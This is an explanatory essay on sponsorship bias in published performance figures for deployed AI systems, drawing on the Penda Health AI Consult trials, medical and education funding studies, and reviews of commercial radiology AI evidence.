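# Sponsorship bias in the reported performance of deployed AI systems

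## Who measures a deployed AI system, and who gains from a good figure

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of sponsored studies to report results more favourable to the sponsor than independent studies of the same thing. A sponsor is anyone with an interest in the result who pays for the study or supplies its product, data or staff. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from medicine, where drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own drugs. The same bias could affect the reported performance of AI systems, which hospitals, employers, insurers and police forces use to make decisions about people or to advise the staff who make them. Most published figures on how well these systems work come from the company that builds or sells the system (the vendor) or the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

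OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with an AI tool named AI Consult than their colleagues made without it. As a clinician fills in each part of Penda's electronic record, the tool sends the notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on. Penda built and uses the tool, and OpenAI sells the underlying model and paid for the study, so both had reason to hope for a good result.

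### What the 16% supports

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, and physicians who did not know which half a visit came from then scored the written records of 5,666 visits. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, the full paper behind the announcement, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) estimate that the tool reduced diagnostic errors by between 7% and 24% (the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data). In absolute terms, they report one diagnostic error avoided per 18 visits. These figures imply that the physicians saw a diagnostic error in about 35 of every 100 visits without the tool and 29 of every 100 with it.

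Interested parties made several of the choices, though. OpenAI selected the 108 physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting, and of the paper's 18 authors, ten work for Penda and seven for OpenAI. The 16% reduction comes from the seven weeks after Penda began coaching clinicians to act on the alerts, partly by showing them how they ranked against their peers. In the month before that, the reduction was 6%, and the interval around it included zero. Penda was still fixing slow responses in that month, so the coaching may not explain the whole difference. The raters saw only the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write a fuller record, and the largest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes. Korom and colleagues disclose the funding, the raters' selection and the coaching. Still, a clinic chain that installs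 the tool without coaching its staff should probably expect a reduction nearer 6% than 16%.

Better notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients, either. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Penda's clinics between April and July 2025, using an almost identical tool and funding from the Gates Foundation. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a harm such as a missed diagnosis. The notes were again better with the tool, but the failure rate was 2.2% with it and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish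 a benefit. It could easily have missed a modest one, because it was planned with enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate.

The two results are compatible. Korom and colleagues scale their figure up to Penda's 400,000 visits a year and get about 22,000 avoided diagnostic errors. Scaling the estimate from Agweyu and colleagues the same way gives about 2,000 avoided treatment failures, though their data would fit anything from 5,200 fewer failures to 400 more. Even if every number in the announcement is right, reading "16% fewer diagnostic errors" as a statement about patients' health goes well beyond the evidence.

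### Accuracy, outcome and efficiency

Accuracy claims about a deployed AI system concern how often its output, or the decision a person makes with its help, matches the right answer, so they depend on who decides what the right answer is. Outcome claims concern whether people end up better off, and efficiency claims concern time or money.

AI Consult has evidence on accuracy, outcomes and efficiency. The 16% figure is a claim about the accuracy of clinicians' decisions, and the 14-day failure rate is an outcome. Agweyu and colleagues found that the model cost about 4 US cents a patient while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents, and that the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. They made those efficiency comparisons after the fact, and the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

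A good result on one measure is weak evidence of a good result on another. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether a generative AI assistant saved time for staff who handle benefits claims in Colorado. Staff liked the assistant, and results were better than historical figures, but it saved no time compared with the control group. Outcome measures also miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. If she is right, the tool may have helped that child greatly, and a 14-day count of treatment failures would quite possibly not have recorded the benefit. However, a single case does not show the tool's average effect.

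### Who gains

The vendor has the simplest interest, because a good figure helps sell the product, as does a well-known customer. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up that offered a prominent law school one of the first academic licences for its platform. The company would gain a client it could announce in a press release, and the school would appear forward-looking, regardless of how well the system worked.

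A deployer's interest changes with time. Before buying, it wants the truth, since it will bear the cost of a system that fails. Afterwards the manager who signed the contract would like to have been right, investors would like to hear about savings, and a regulator may be asking for reassurance. American government agencies show how this works without anyone stating a falsehood. A law of 1993 obliges them to set goals and report results, and agencies learned to choose goals they could meet. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in 164 days on average in 2023, took 218, and set its goal for 2025 at 215. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its predictive system for picking out suspicious travellers and cargo was over target on every performance measure. The measures covered such things as uptime and the value of narcotics seized, and none covered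 false alarms. (The interest can also run the other way. A deployer that wants a lower price at renewal has a use for a bad figure.)

Whoever carries out the evaluation has interests too. An academic team needs a publishable result and continued access to the data, and a commercial auditor needs the next contract. A regulator can be blamed for approving a harmful product or for delaying a useful one, and usually has to rely on material from the vendor. It may also have no say, as when Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. The patients, claimants and job applicants harmed by errors need an accurate figure more than a favourable one, but have the least influence over it. The 2025 Penda study collected patients' own views through follow-up phone calls, which 39% of them answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult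 said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

### Bias, fraud, chance and new data

Sponsorship bias is a tendency across many studies, and several other things can make a reported figure too high, so no one can identify the bias from a single study. Showing it requires comparing sponsored and independent studies of the same thing, ideally with similar people and the same outcome.

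Sponsorship bias can occur without fraud (inventing or falsifying data). Even when every number is correct, a sponsor can influence the result by choosing the weeks that count, the raters, the headline outcome or what the system is compared with.

Chance produces both flattering and unflattering results, and its effect shrinks as studies get larger. Bias pushes results in one direction and does not shrink with study size. Chance becomes a source of bias when a company runs ten small trials and publishes only the best two.

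A model's performance also ordinarily drops when it is used on people or in places that were not part of its development, and an academic team with nothing to sell would see the same drop. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating AI in health care, attributes most failures of predictive performance in that field to differences between populations. It cites the sepsis warning model of the records company Epic, which did far worse in an outside test than its advertised figure. The sponsor's interest plays a part when the vendor keeps quoting the original figure after the drop is known. It is hard to say how much of any one gap comes from each cause.

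### The measures, on 1,000 invented cases

Suppose a hospital runs an alert for a dangerous infection on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have it.

| | Has the infection | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system detects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases for which it sends no alert, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or 30%. A vendor can quote the 90% in good faith even though most of the alerts that nurses receive are false. Positive predictive value also rises as the condition becomes more common. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the infection, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 160 of 240 alerts would be correct, or 67%. Simple accuracy, the share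 of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is 89.5% here, but a system that never sent an alert would score 95%.

Most such alerts begin as a score, and the hospital picks the cut-off above which the alarm sounds. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, so it doesn't depend on the cut-off. With 50 cases and 950 non-cases there are 47,500 pairs, and if the true case scores higher in 44,175 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two hospitals can run a model with the same AUROC and have very different numbers of false alarms if they pick different cut-offs.

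None of this shows whether the alert helps patients. The usual way to find out is a randomised trial, which assigns the system to patients by lottery so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Suppose the alert is on for 500 of the 1,000 patients and off for the other 500, and that 40 patients in the first group and 50 in the second end up in intensive care. The risk ratio is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.8, which a press release would report as "20% fewer". The absolute difference is 2 patients in 100. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.19, so the result is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction to a 19% increase. Some studies, including the one by Agweyu and colleagues, instead report an odds ratio, which here divides the odds of 40 to 460 by the odds of 50 to 450 and comes to 0.78. The two ratios are close when events are rare.

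When a result is a quantity rather than a yes or no, researchers often divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual values spread. If nurses spend 20 minutes per patient without the alert and 19 with it, and the standard deviation is 5 minutes, the effect size is 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers can then compare a trial that measured minutes with one that measured test scores.

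### Why independent figures are scarce

An evaluation is strictly independent if the vendor and deployer do not directly pay for it, do not design it, and cannot suppress it. Even the trial by Agweyu and colleagues falls a little short of this, because Penda staff helped design it. Two of its authors also hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the study. Most deployed systems get no evaluation nearly as independent as this trial.

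Part of the reason is that deployers seldom test their systems thoroughly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, 66% had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 53% had checked for bias. A third had not checked most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitored them after deployment. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, gives a higher figure of 82% for accuracy checks from a federal brief on the same year, presumably because it includes hospitals that checked only some of their models. Both figures are self-reported by hospitals, and checking accuracy takes much less work than running a trial with a control group.

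Governments are not clearly better at evaluating their own AI systems. Ho and colleagues note that the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024 and mentioned none of them in its evaluation plan for 2025. The US Treasury has over 100,000 staff and fewer than five full-time evaluators. A rigorous trial costs money, requires withholding a new tool from half the staff, and may embarrass the people who would have to commission it.

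Vendors can also restrict who tests their systems. The licence the start-up offered the law school barred any "test or review" of the system. The school negotiated the restriction's removal at the last minute, but Ho and colleagues suspect it may have been standard in the vendor's contracts, in which case other customers have presumably signed it. A vendor can also appear to permit a test without handing over the system. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy*, which concerns software that outlines organs and tumours on scans, mentions vendors who ask for a hospital's data and send back the finished outlines without letting the hospital use the product. The hospital then has to trust that the outlines came straight from the software it would be buying.

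Penda is among the more open cases. Its full instructions to the model are public, and outsiders can rent a demonstration copy for $700 plus up to $500 a month if Penda and its records supplier approve. But the model belongs to OpenAI, and models change quickly. The trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues advise treating the result as a snapshot. A vendor that dislikes an independent figure can often correctly reply that it describes an old version.

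## How funding changes results in medicine and education

Most reports of clinical trials name the funder, so an analyst can collect the trials of a class of drugs, sort them by who paid, and count how often each group's results favoured the drug. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s. These usually show a difference between the groups, but its cause is harder to establish because a company that pays for a trial also picks the product it tests.

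### The Cochrane review

In 2017, Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled much of this work for Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Their review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, draws on 75 papers that together cover more than 8,000 trials. Each paper compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies funded in other ways. The reviewers calculated risk ratios by dividing the share of sponsored studies with a given feature by the share of other studies with that feature.

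| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

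If 50 of every 100 independent studies reach a conclusion in favour of the product, a risk ratio of 1.34 means that 67 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The ratio compares how often studies favour the product, not how large a benefit they report, so a trial that barely favours a drug counts the same as one that finds a dramatic effect. Nineteen of the papers compared effect sizes, but they reported them too differently for the reviewers to combine. This makes it hard to correct a figure like "16% fewer diagnostic errors", which is a claim about size.

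The 0.83 compares how often sponsored and independent studies drew conclusions that matched their results. If 90 of every 100 independent studies did so, only about 75 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Part of the gap in conclusions therefore seems to come from how authors describe what they found. The evidence for this is thin, with only six papers and an interval that almost reaches 1. The reviewers also rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality and the evidence on efficacy results as moderate, which is a reason to rely more on the 1.27 for efficacy results than on the better-known 1.34 for conclusions.

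Poor methods do not account for the difference. Reviewers of medical evidence normally check a trial for risk of bias by asking how the investigators generated the random sequence, whether they kept the next assignment hidden, whether patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment (blinding), how many patients dropped out, and whether the report omits outcomes. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on these checks, and better on blinding. The Cochrane reviewers concluded that an industry bias exists that the standard checks cannot explain. The checks concern how carefully a team carried out the trial it published. A careful trial can still compare a drug with a weak alternative, and reviewers cannot check trials that were never published.

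The review's search ended in 2015, and the 2017 version was still the one on Cochrane's site in August 2026, so more recent evidence has to come from other studies.

### The most cited trials

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 600 trials published since 2019 that had the most citations by the end of 2022. Companies paid for at least part of 409 of them, and in 364 of those (89%) the abstract's conclusion favoured the sponsor's product. The rate was 92% where companies were the only funders and 80% where they shared the cost. In 125 of the 600 trials, only company statisticians analysed the data.

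These numbers are weak evidence of bias, and Siena and colleagues write that they do not necessarily prove it. Trials with no company product in them have no sponsor to favour, so there is no rate from independent trials to compare with the 89%. Doctors also cite a trial partly because the treatment worked, so a trial of a failed drug is less likely to reach the top 600, whoever paid for it.

*Outcomes, Interventions and Funding in Randomised Research Published in High-Impact Journals* covers 356 trials and reports almost no gap. In industry-funded trials, 44% of treatments showed a benefit on the trial's main outcome, against 41% in the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. The contrast with 89% is probably due in large part to what each team counted. Siena and colleagues accepted a favourable conclusion about a subgroup of patients, a finding that the new product was no worse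 than the old one, or a favourable statement on safety where the trial made no comment on effectiveness. Counting only the main outcome gives a trial far fewer ways to qualify as favourable. The comparison between industry-funded and other trials is also imperfect, since drugs made up 77% of the treatments in the first group and 44% in the second.

Siena and colleagues found that trials funded only by industry published their full protocols more often than other trials (92% against 72%) but almost never let others use their data (1 of 303 trials, against 15 of 297). Of all 600 trials, three had already made both their data and analysis code open to others. Readers can therefore usually find out what a company planned to do but can rarely rerun its analysis.

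### Perhaps companies test better products

The evidence so far could have an innocent explanation. A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, so companies have good reason to drop their weaker candidates first. A university team may instead be testing an old drug for a new use or a programme of lifestyle advice. If companies bring better products to trial, their trials should succeed more often even when everyone involved is honest. An AI vendor could make the same argument, since the companies that publish evaluations may be the ones whose systems work.

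The defence that sponsors get better results because they have better products hardly applies to meat. Marion Nestle, who writes about the food industry on the site Food Politics, summarises a 2025 review by López-Moreno and colleagues of 44 studies on meat and the risk of heart disease. Two thirds had links to the meat industry. Of the independent studies, 73% reported results unfavourable to meat and the rest were neutral. Of the linked studies, 79% were neutral, 21% were favourable and none was unfavourable. The linked studies may have compared meat with different diets than the independent ones did, and a count of verdicts cannot rule that out. The neutral results also help the industry, because a sponsor whose product may do harm gains a lot from a study that finds no difference.

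A proper answer to the objection has to hold the product fixed and change only the funder.

### The same two drugs under different funders

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, does this for antidepressants and antipsychotics. These drugs suit the purpose because different parties have tested the same pairs of them against each other many times. Wyeth, for example, introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and then funded trials of it against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, and in one of the three with other funding. Every trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor those assessing them knew who was taking which drug, and every trial compared the same two molecules. If Effexor's advantage were a property of the drug, it should not depend on who paid. (Three trials are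 too few to settle the matter on their own. If the funder made no difference, a split this uneven would still arise by chance about one time in eight.)

Oostrom's main analysis extends the example to 509 published trials with 1,215 treatment arms, or groups of patients assigned to the same treatment. An arm counts as sponsored if the maker or marketer of its drug funded the trial, supplied an author, published the data on its own site, or appears in the authors' conflicts of interest or acknowledgements. A trial of two rival drugs can therefore have only one sponsored arm.

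Trials of paroxetine against a placebo illustrate the calculation. When paroxetine's maker was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% on placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The difference between the two advantages gives a sponsorship effect of 14 points. Patients in the sponsored trials also did better on placebo, so comparing 47% with 25% directly would overstate the sponsorship effect.

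Oostrom puts all the drug pairs on a common scale and finds that, on average, a drug appears 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker is involved than when the same drug faces the same comparison without the maker. That is 49% of the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or weakest arm in its trial, which is 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsored arms were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, on a base of 24%, and 28 points more likely to be the best arm in the trial, on a base of 39%.

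This design answers the objection because a better drug should look better in everyone's trials, so comparing trials that differ only in their funder removes the effect of drug quality. Oostrom acknowledges that companies fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do, and that they test them against weaker rivals. Both practices inflate a simple comparison like Cochrane's, and the 0.17 is what remains after removing their effects.

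The estimate varies a fair amount with the method. It falls to about 0.14 after adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market, which addresses the concern that drugs look best in the early trials that win them approval. It falls to 0.10, on a base of 0.30, when large trials count for more than small ones, which makes the gap about a third instead of a half. The effect is clear for antidepressants (0.22) but too small to distinguish from zero for antipsychotics (0.09). It also depends on who funded the trials being compared with the company's. The gap is 39% of the average advantage when universities and governments funded them and 83% when a competing company did, presumably because the two companies have opposing interests. A hospital comparing a vendor's figure with an independent one is closer to the 39% case.

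#### Where the gap comes from

A sponsor could influence a trial's design or which results become public. Oostrom finds little evidence of influence on design in the characteristics measured. Sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and enrolled slightly older patients, but they were similar to other trials in size, length, dose, severity of illness and dropout rate. Together, the measured characteristics predict only 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the interval around that estimate runs from −38% to 45%, so design could still play a substantial role.

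Selective publication explains more of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom had data on 77 trials that never appeared in a journal. An extra standard deviation of efficacy raised the chance of publication by about 15 percentage points for sponsored arms, but by only 3 points for other arms, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies were apparently less likely to publish trials in which their drugs performed poorly.

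How much of the 0.17 publication bias accounts for depends on how many unpublished trials there are, which is unknown. Counting each known unpublished trial once shrinks the effect by 20%, but those are surely a small part of the total. Oostrom checked 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had entered in a public register between 2006 and 2010 and could find results for 23% of them, which suggests that about four trials were run for every one with results available. If each known unpublished trial is counted four times, the effect shrinks by about half. If every trial in the data represents four, and the missing ones resemble the known unpublished ones, it shrinks by about 90%. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. Publication bias seems well supported as the largest identified cause, but the claim that it explains most of the effect relies on the last and strongest assumption.

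If hidden trials are the problem, requiring companies to declare trials in advance should help. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been publicly registered before the first patient enrolled. The sponsorship effect is 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Registered trials show almost no sponsorship effect, compared with 0.19 for unregistered ones, although that difference is statistically weaker and only 12% of the sample was registered. The timing of the drop fits the journals' rule, but a 2007 US law also required companies to report results, and attitudes to openness were shifting, so the data are not enough to isolate the effect of registration. Companies can also register a trial without publishing its results, and most registered trials still had no visible results.

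#### What the design leaves open

Oostrom's method works only for products that someone other than the maker has tested. In this sample, those were mainly older drugs, especially ones whose patents had expired. The method cannot be used for new drugs or AI systems that only their makers have tested, which includes most AI systems.

The trials may also have differed in ways nobody recorded, such as how closely staff monitored patients or how reliably patients took their pills. In an interview for Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect*, Oostrom added that the papers had no reliable information on side effects. Psychiatric trials are also unusual because a clinician scores the patient's behaviour on a rating scale, which leaves more discretion than a blood test. The effect could therefore be smaller where outcomes depend less on judgement.

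### A smaller gap across all of medicine

Other researchers have compared trials within meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials of much the same treatment. These comparisons match trials less closely than Oostrom's but cover far more of medicine. In *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) pooled eight such studies, with 2,725 trials. They report a ratio of odds ratios, and a ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerate the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so they could not show that funding mattered.

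The result depended on what the original researchers had recorded. Where they had recorded only whether a company paid, the ratio was 1.06, which if anything points in the opposite direction. Where they had assessed the risk that the funder influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they still ask for confirmation. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger project, still under way, with a database of 4,936 trials. It gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from the database's largest component. Nobody had reported the funding source for 35% of the trials in the database.

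The 12% exaggeration can't be compared directly with Oostrom's 49%, because the two figures measure different things. Suppose independent trials find that a treatment cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, an odds ratio of 0.80. Multiplying by 0.88 gives 0.70, so sponsored trials would report a 30% cut, making the benefit look about one and a half times as large. If the treatment truly halved the odds, the same bias would turn a 50% cut into 56%. A small bias therefore distorts modest effects most, and many of the effects that vendors claim for AI tools are modest.

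The difference between the findings may also be real. Recording only that a company paid for a trial groups a drug's maker with the maker of its rival, although their interests are opposite, whereas Oostrom linked each interest to a particular drug. This would help explain why commercial funding as such appears harmless in the pooled data, but it is a guess. The variety of conditions and outcomes in the wider set of trials could explain the difference just as well.

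Medical devices are the closest comparison for AI, since regulators generally treat diagnostic software as a device, but they are also the products for which the evidence is thinnest. The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsorship had much the same association with conclusions in device studies as in drug studies, but only four papers allowed the comparison. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, a survey of trials from 2013 to 2015, found that for-profit funding was associated with larger effects than non-profit funding in cancer, infectious disease and neurology, but not in diabetes or cardiovascular disease. It found no difference by funder in trials of devices and procedures.

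### Developers and independent evaluators in education

School programmes are in some ways a closer parallel to AI systems than pills are. A reading programme is a product with a developer, it works only through the people who use it, and teachers know whether they are using it. American law also gives developers a strong reason to want good study results, since low-performing schools must choose programmes backed by evidence to get federal improvement money.

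*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* summarises a 2020 analysis by Wolf, Morrison and colleagues of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's collection of studies that meet its quality standards. They compared evaluations that a developer carried out or paid for with independent ones. Within the same programme, the developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times as large, after adjustment for features of the study and the programme. If an independent study found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations in reading scores, a typical developer's study would report 0.34.

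Comparing developer and independent studies of the same programme serves the same purpose as Oostrom's drug pairs. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *RESEARCH Methods / Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021) reproduces the abstract of the full paper, in which Wolf and colleagues conclude that the programmes developers evaluated "were not simply more effective" than the others. The evidence for this is fairly limited. The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, an article on a 2019 draft, counts 73 developer studies and 96 independent ones, with both kinds available for only 18 programmes. In the draft, the gap for those 18 was 80%. The match is also looser than with drugs, because two trials of a reading programme can differ in the edition, teacher training and final test, while two trials of Prozac use the same molecule.

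Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing findings more often than independent researchers do. A government or foundation that pays for a study expects a report whatever the outcome, whereas a developer can quietly decline to release one. Wolf suspects that failed trials tend to be relabeled as "pilots" afterward.

Other causes are choices made within a published study, where researchers have more freedom in education than in psychiatry. Timothy Shanahan, a reading specialist, described one example to The Hechinger Report. A study dropped struggling pupils from the programme's group if they did not finish, but kept weak readers in the control group, which would make the programme look better even if it taught nothing. Developers also write their own tests, which can match the programme's content so closely that pupils in other classes have little chance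 to do well. Cheung and Slavin's 2016 study, which Best Evidence Encyclopedia also summarises, examined 645 evaluations of reading, mathematics and science programmes. It found effects roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones, and about twice as large in small trials as in large ones. The difference between tests shows how much the choice of test can change a result, but it does not measure sponsorship bias, because not everyone who writes their own test has a product to sell.

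Some studies did not disclose that the developer had funded them, so Wolf often had to ask the researchers who had paid. When Wolf presented the results at a conference and asked whether they surprised anyone, everyone said no.

### Which parts carry over to AI

Like drug companies, AI vendors have a financial stake in their results, and they probably have more opportunity to release those results selectively. A drug trial needs patients, clinics and an ethics committee, so even an unpublished one leaves traces. A vendor can run a model over stored records several times with different settings and keep only the best run, without leaving any evidence that an outsider could find. If hidden results are the main cause of the gap in psychiatric trials, they could have a larger effect on AI figures.

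The rules that seem to have reduced the gap mostly do not reach AI. The medical journals' rule covers clinical trials, so it applies to a randomised trial of an AI tool on patients, such as the one Agweyu and colleagues ran in Nairobi. It does not apply when a vendor tests hiring software on last year's applicants. The rule also works because drug companies need journal articles to show to doctors. A software company can sell with a press release. (Even in medicine the pressure is limited. Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half of trials comply with the US law on reporting results, and as of 2020 no company had paid a fine under it.)

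Drug trials also have detailed conventions for what to decide in advance. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 34-item checklist for trial protocols. The items include the name of the register, the funder's role in the design and analysis, the reason for choosing the comparator, and the main outcome, including when staff will measure it. A similar plan for AI Consult would specify in advance whether the headline figure covers the weeks before or after the clinics began coaching their staff.

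Oostrom could compare trials decades apart because the drugs had not changed and the outcome measures hardly had. Of the antidepressant trials, 85% used the same depression scale, and the standard measure of success was a fall of at least half in the score at about eight weeks. By contrast, an AI vendor may replace the model between its own test and the independent one, and one company may report AUROC where another reports hours saved. These differences make sponsorship bias harder to measure in AI and give sponsors more choices they can make in their own favour. In both respects AI evaluation looks more like education research, where the gap was 1.7, than like drug trials since 2005. But none of these ratios can be applied directly to AI results as a discount, because they come from products that behave differently and studies that measured different things.

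Companies' performance claims are often easier to check for AI than for drugs. To repeat a company's antidepressant trial, an independent team has to recruit and treat hundreds of patients. If the vendor allows it, a hospital can often check an AI system's reported accuracy by running the software on records it already holds, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

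## Which results on commercial AI products are published

For many commercial AI products, nobody has published a test on data not used to train the product. In radiology, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, listed 100 products with the CE mark, which a medical device needs before a company can sell it in Europe. They looked for peer-reviewed papers that tested each product on such data, and asked the vendors for any they had missed. They found none for 64 of the products. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, most of which measured how accurately the software read scans on its own. Only 18 products had a paper on whether the software affected a doctor's diagnosis, a patient's treatment or health, or costs.

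A product with no published paper may still have been tested. A vendor may show a regulator results that it never publishes, and in 2021 Europe had no public database where a buyer could look up the evidence behind a CE mark. European rules also require vendors to monitor how their products perform after sale, but vendors do not have to publish what they find, as Ward reports in *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*. Vendors therefore presumably hold results that buyers have never seen, and they can choose which ones to release without misreporting any of them.

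Ward's article covers a follow-up by Antonissen and colleagues (2025), who counted 173 radiology products on the European market in March 2023. The share with peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, and the number of studies from 237 to 639. Some of this improvement probably came from researchers having had more time to test the typical product, since companies launched 44 new products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and only four in 2022. The number of products without a paper hardly changed, from 64 to about 59.

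Narrower reviews have found similar results. *Eleven Takeaways from New Analysis of CT-Based AI for Lung Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2026) summarises a review of 16 CE-marked products that look for signs of lung cancer on CT scans. Six had no peer-reviewed evidence. The other ten had 60 studies between them, of which four were prospective, meaning that researchers gathered new cases instead of using old scans. None of the 60 measured whether patients ended up better off. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 approved devices that analyse images of the eye, and 131 studies. Seven devices had no published study, eight had only one, and the most-studied device had 22.

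### Who writes the studies that do appear

Van Leeuwen and colleagues classed a paper as independent if the vendor had neither helped fund it nor supplied an author, and 116 of their 237 papers (49%) qualified. In the eye review, Ong and colleagues classed 50 of 131 studies (38%) as independent of the manufacturer. Of the other 81, 80 had an author affiliated with the manufacturer, but only 14 had direct funding from it. Sorting AI studies by funding alone would therefore tend to hide any difference between the groups, since in this review it would put 67 studies with manufacturer-affiliated authors in the "unfunded" group.

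Vendors also influence which independent studies can happen. Only 10 of the 131 eye studies compared two or more devices directly. In three such comparisons led by researchers, several manufacturers did not reply to the invitation or withdrew, citing commercial reasons or giving none, so the comparisons could not show whether their devices performed worse than the others. Some of these companies may have had good reasons unrelated to accuracy, but outsiders cannot tell.

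### Accuracy by funder

In *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, Husarek, Hess and colleagues (2024) pooled 17 studies of software for detecting broken bones on X-rays. Fifteen of these studies tested the software on its own, four with industry funding and eleven without. The last two rows of the table apply the pooled figures to an invented set of 1,000 X-rays, 300 of which show a fracture.

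| | Funded studies | Unfunded studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.97) | 0.89 (0.82 to 0.94) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.83 to 0.90) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.93) |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Fractures found, of 300 | 282 | 267 |
| False alarms, of 700 | 98 | 70 |

Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is a rough single measure of accuracy, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. By this measure the two groups are almost the same. The software in the funded studies found 15 more fractures and raised 28 more false alarms per 1,000 X-rays, and lowering a product's cut-off has the same effect. The groups seem to differ in operating point, but it is not clear that they differ in accuracy. A vendor can still benefit by quoting the 94% in its brochure and leaving out the 86%.

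The result looks slightly different when measured by the diagnostic odds ratio, which divides the odds of an alarm when there is a fracture by the odds of an alarm when there is not. This ratio is about 96 for the funded studies and 73 for the unfunded ones, but the intervals are so wide that chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Husarek and colleagues did not test the difference statistically, and with four studies in one group, a test would have had little power.

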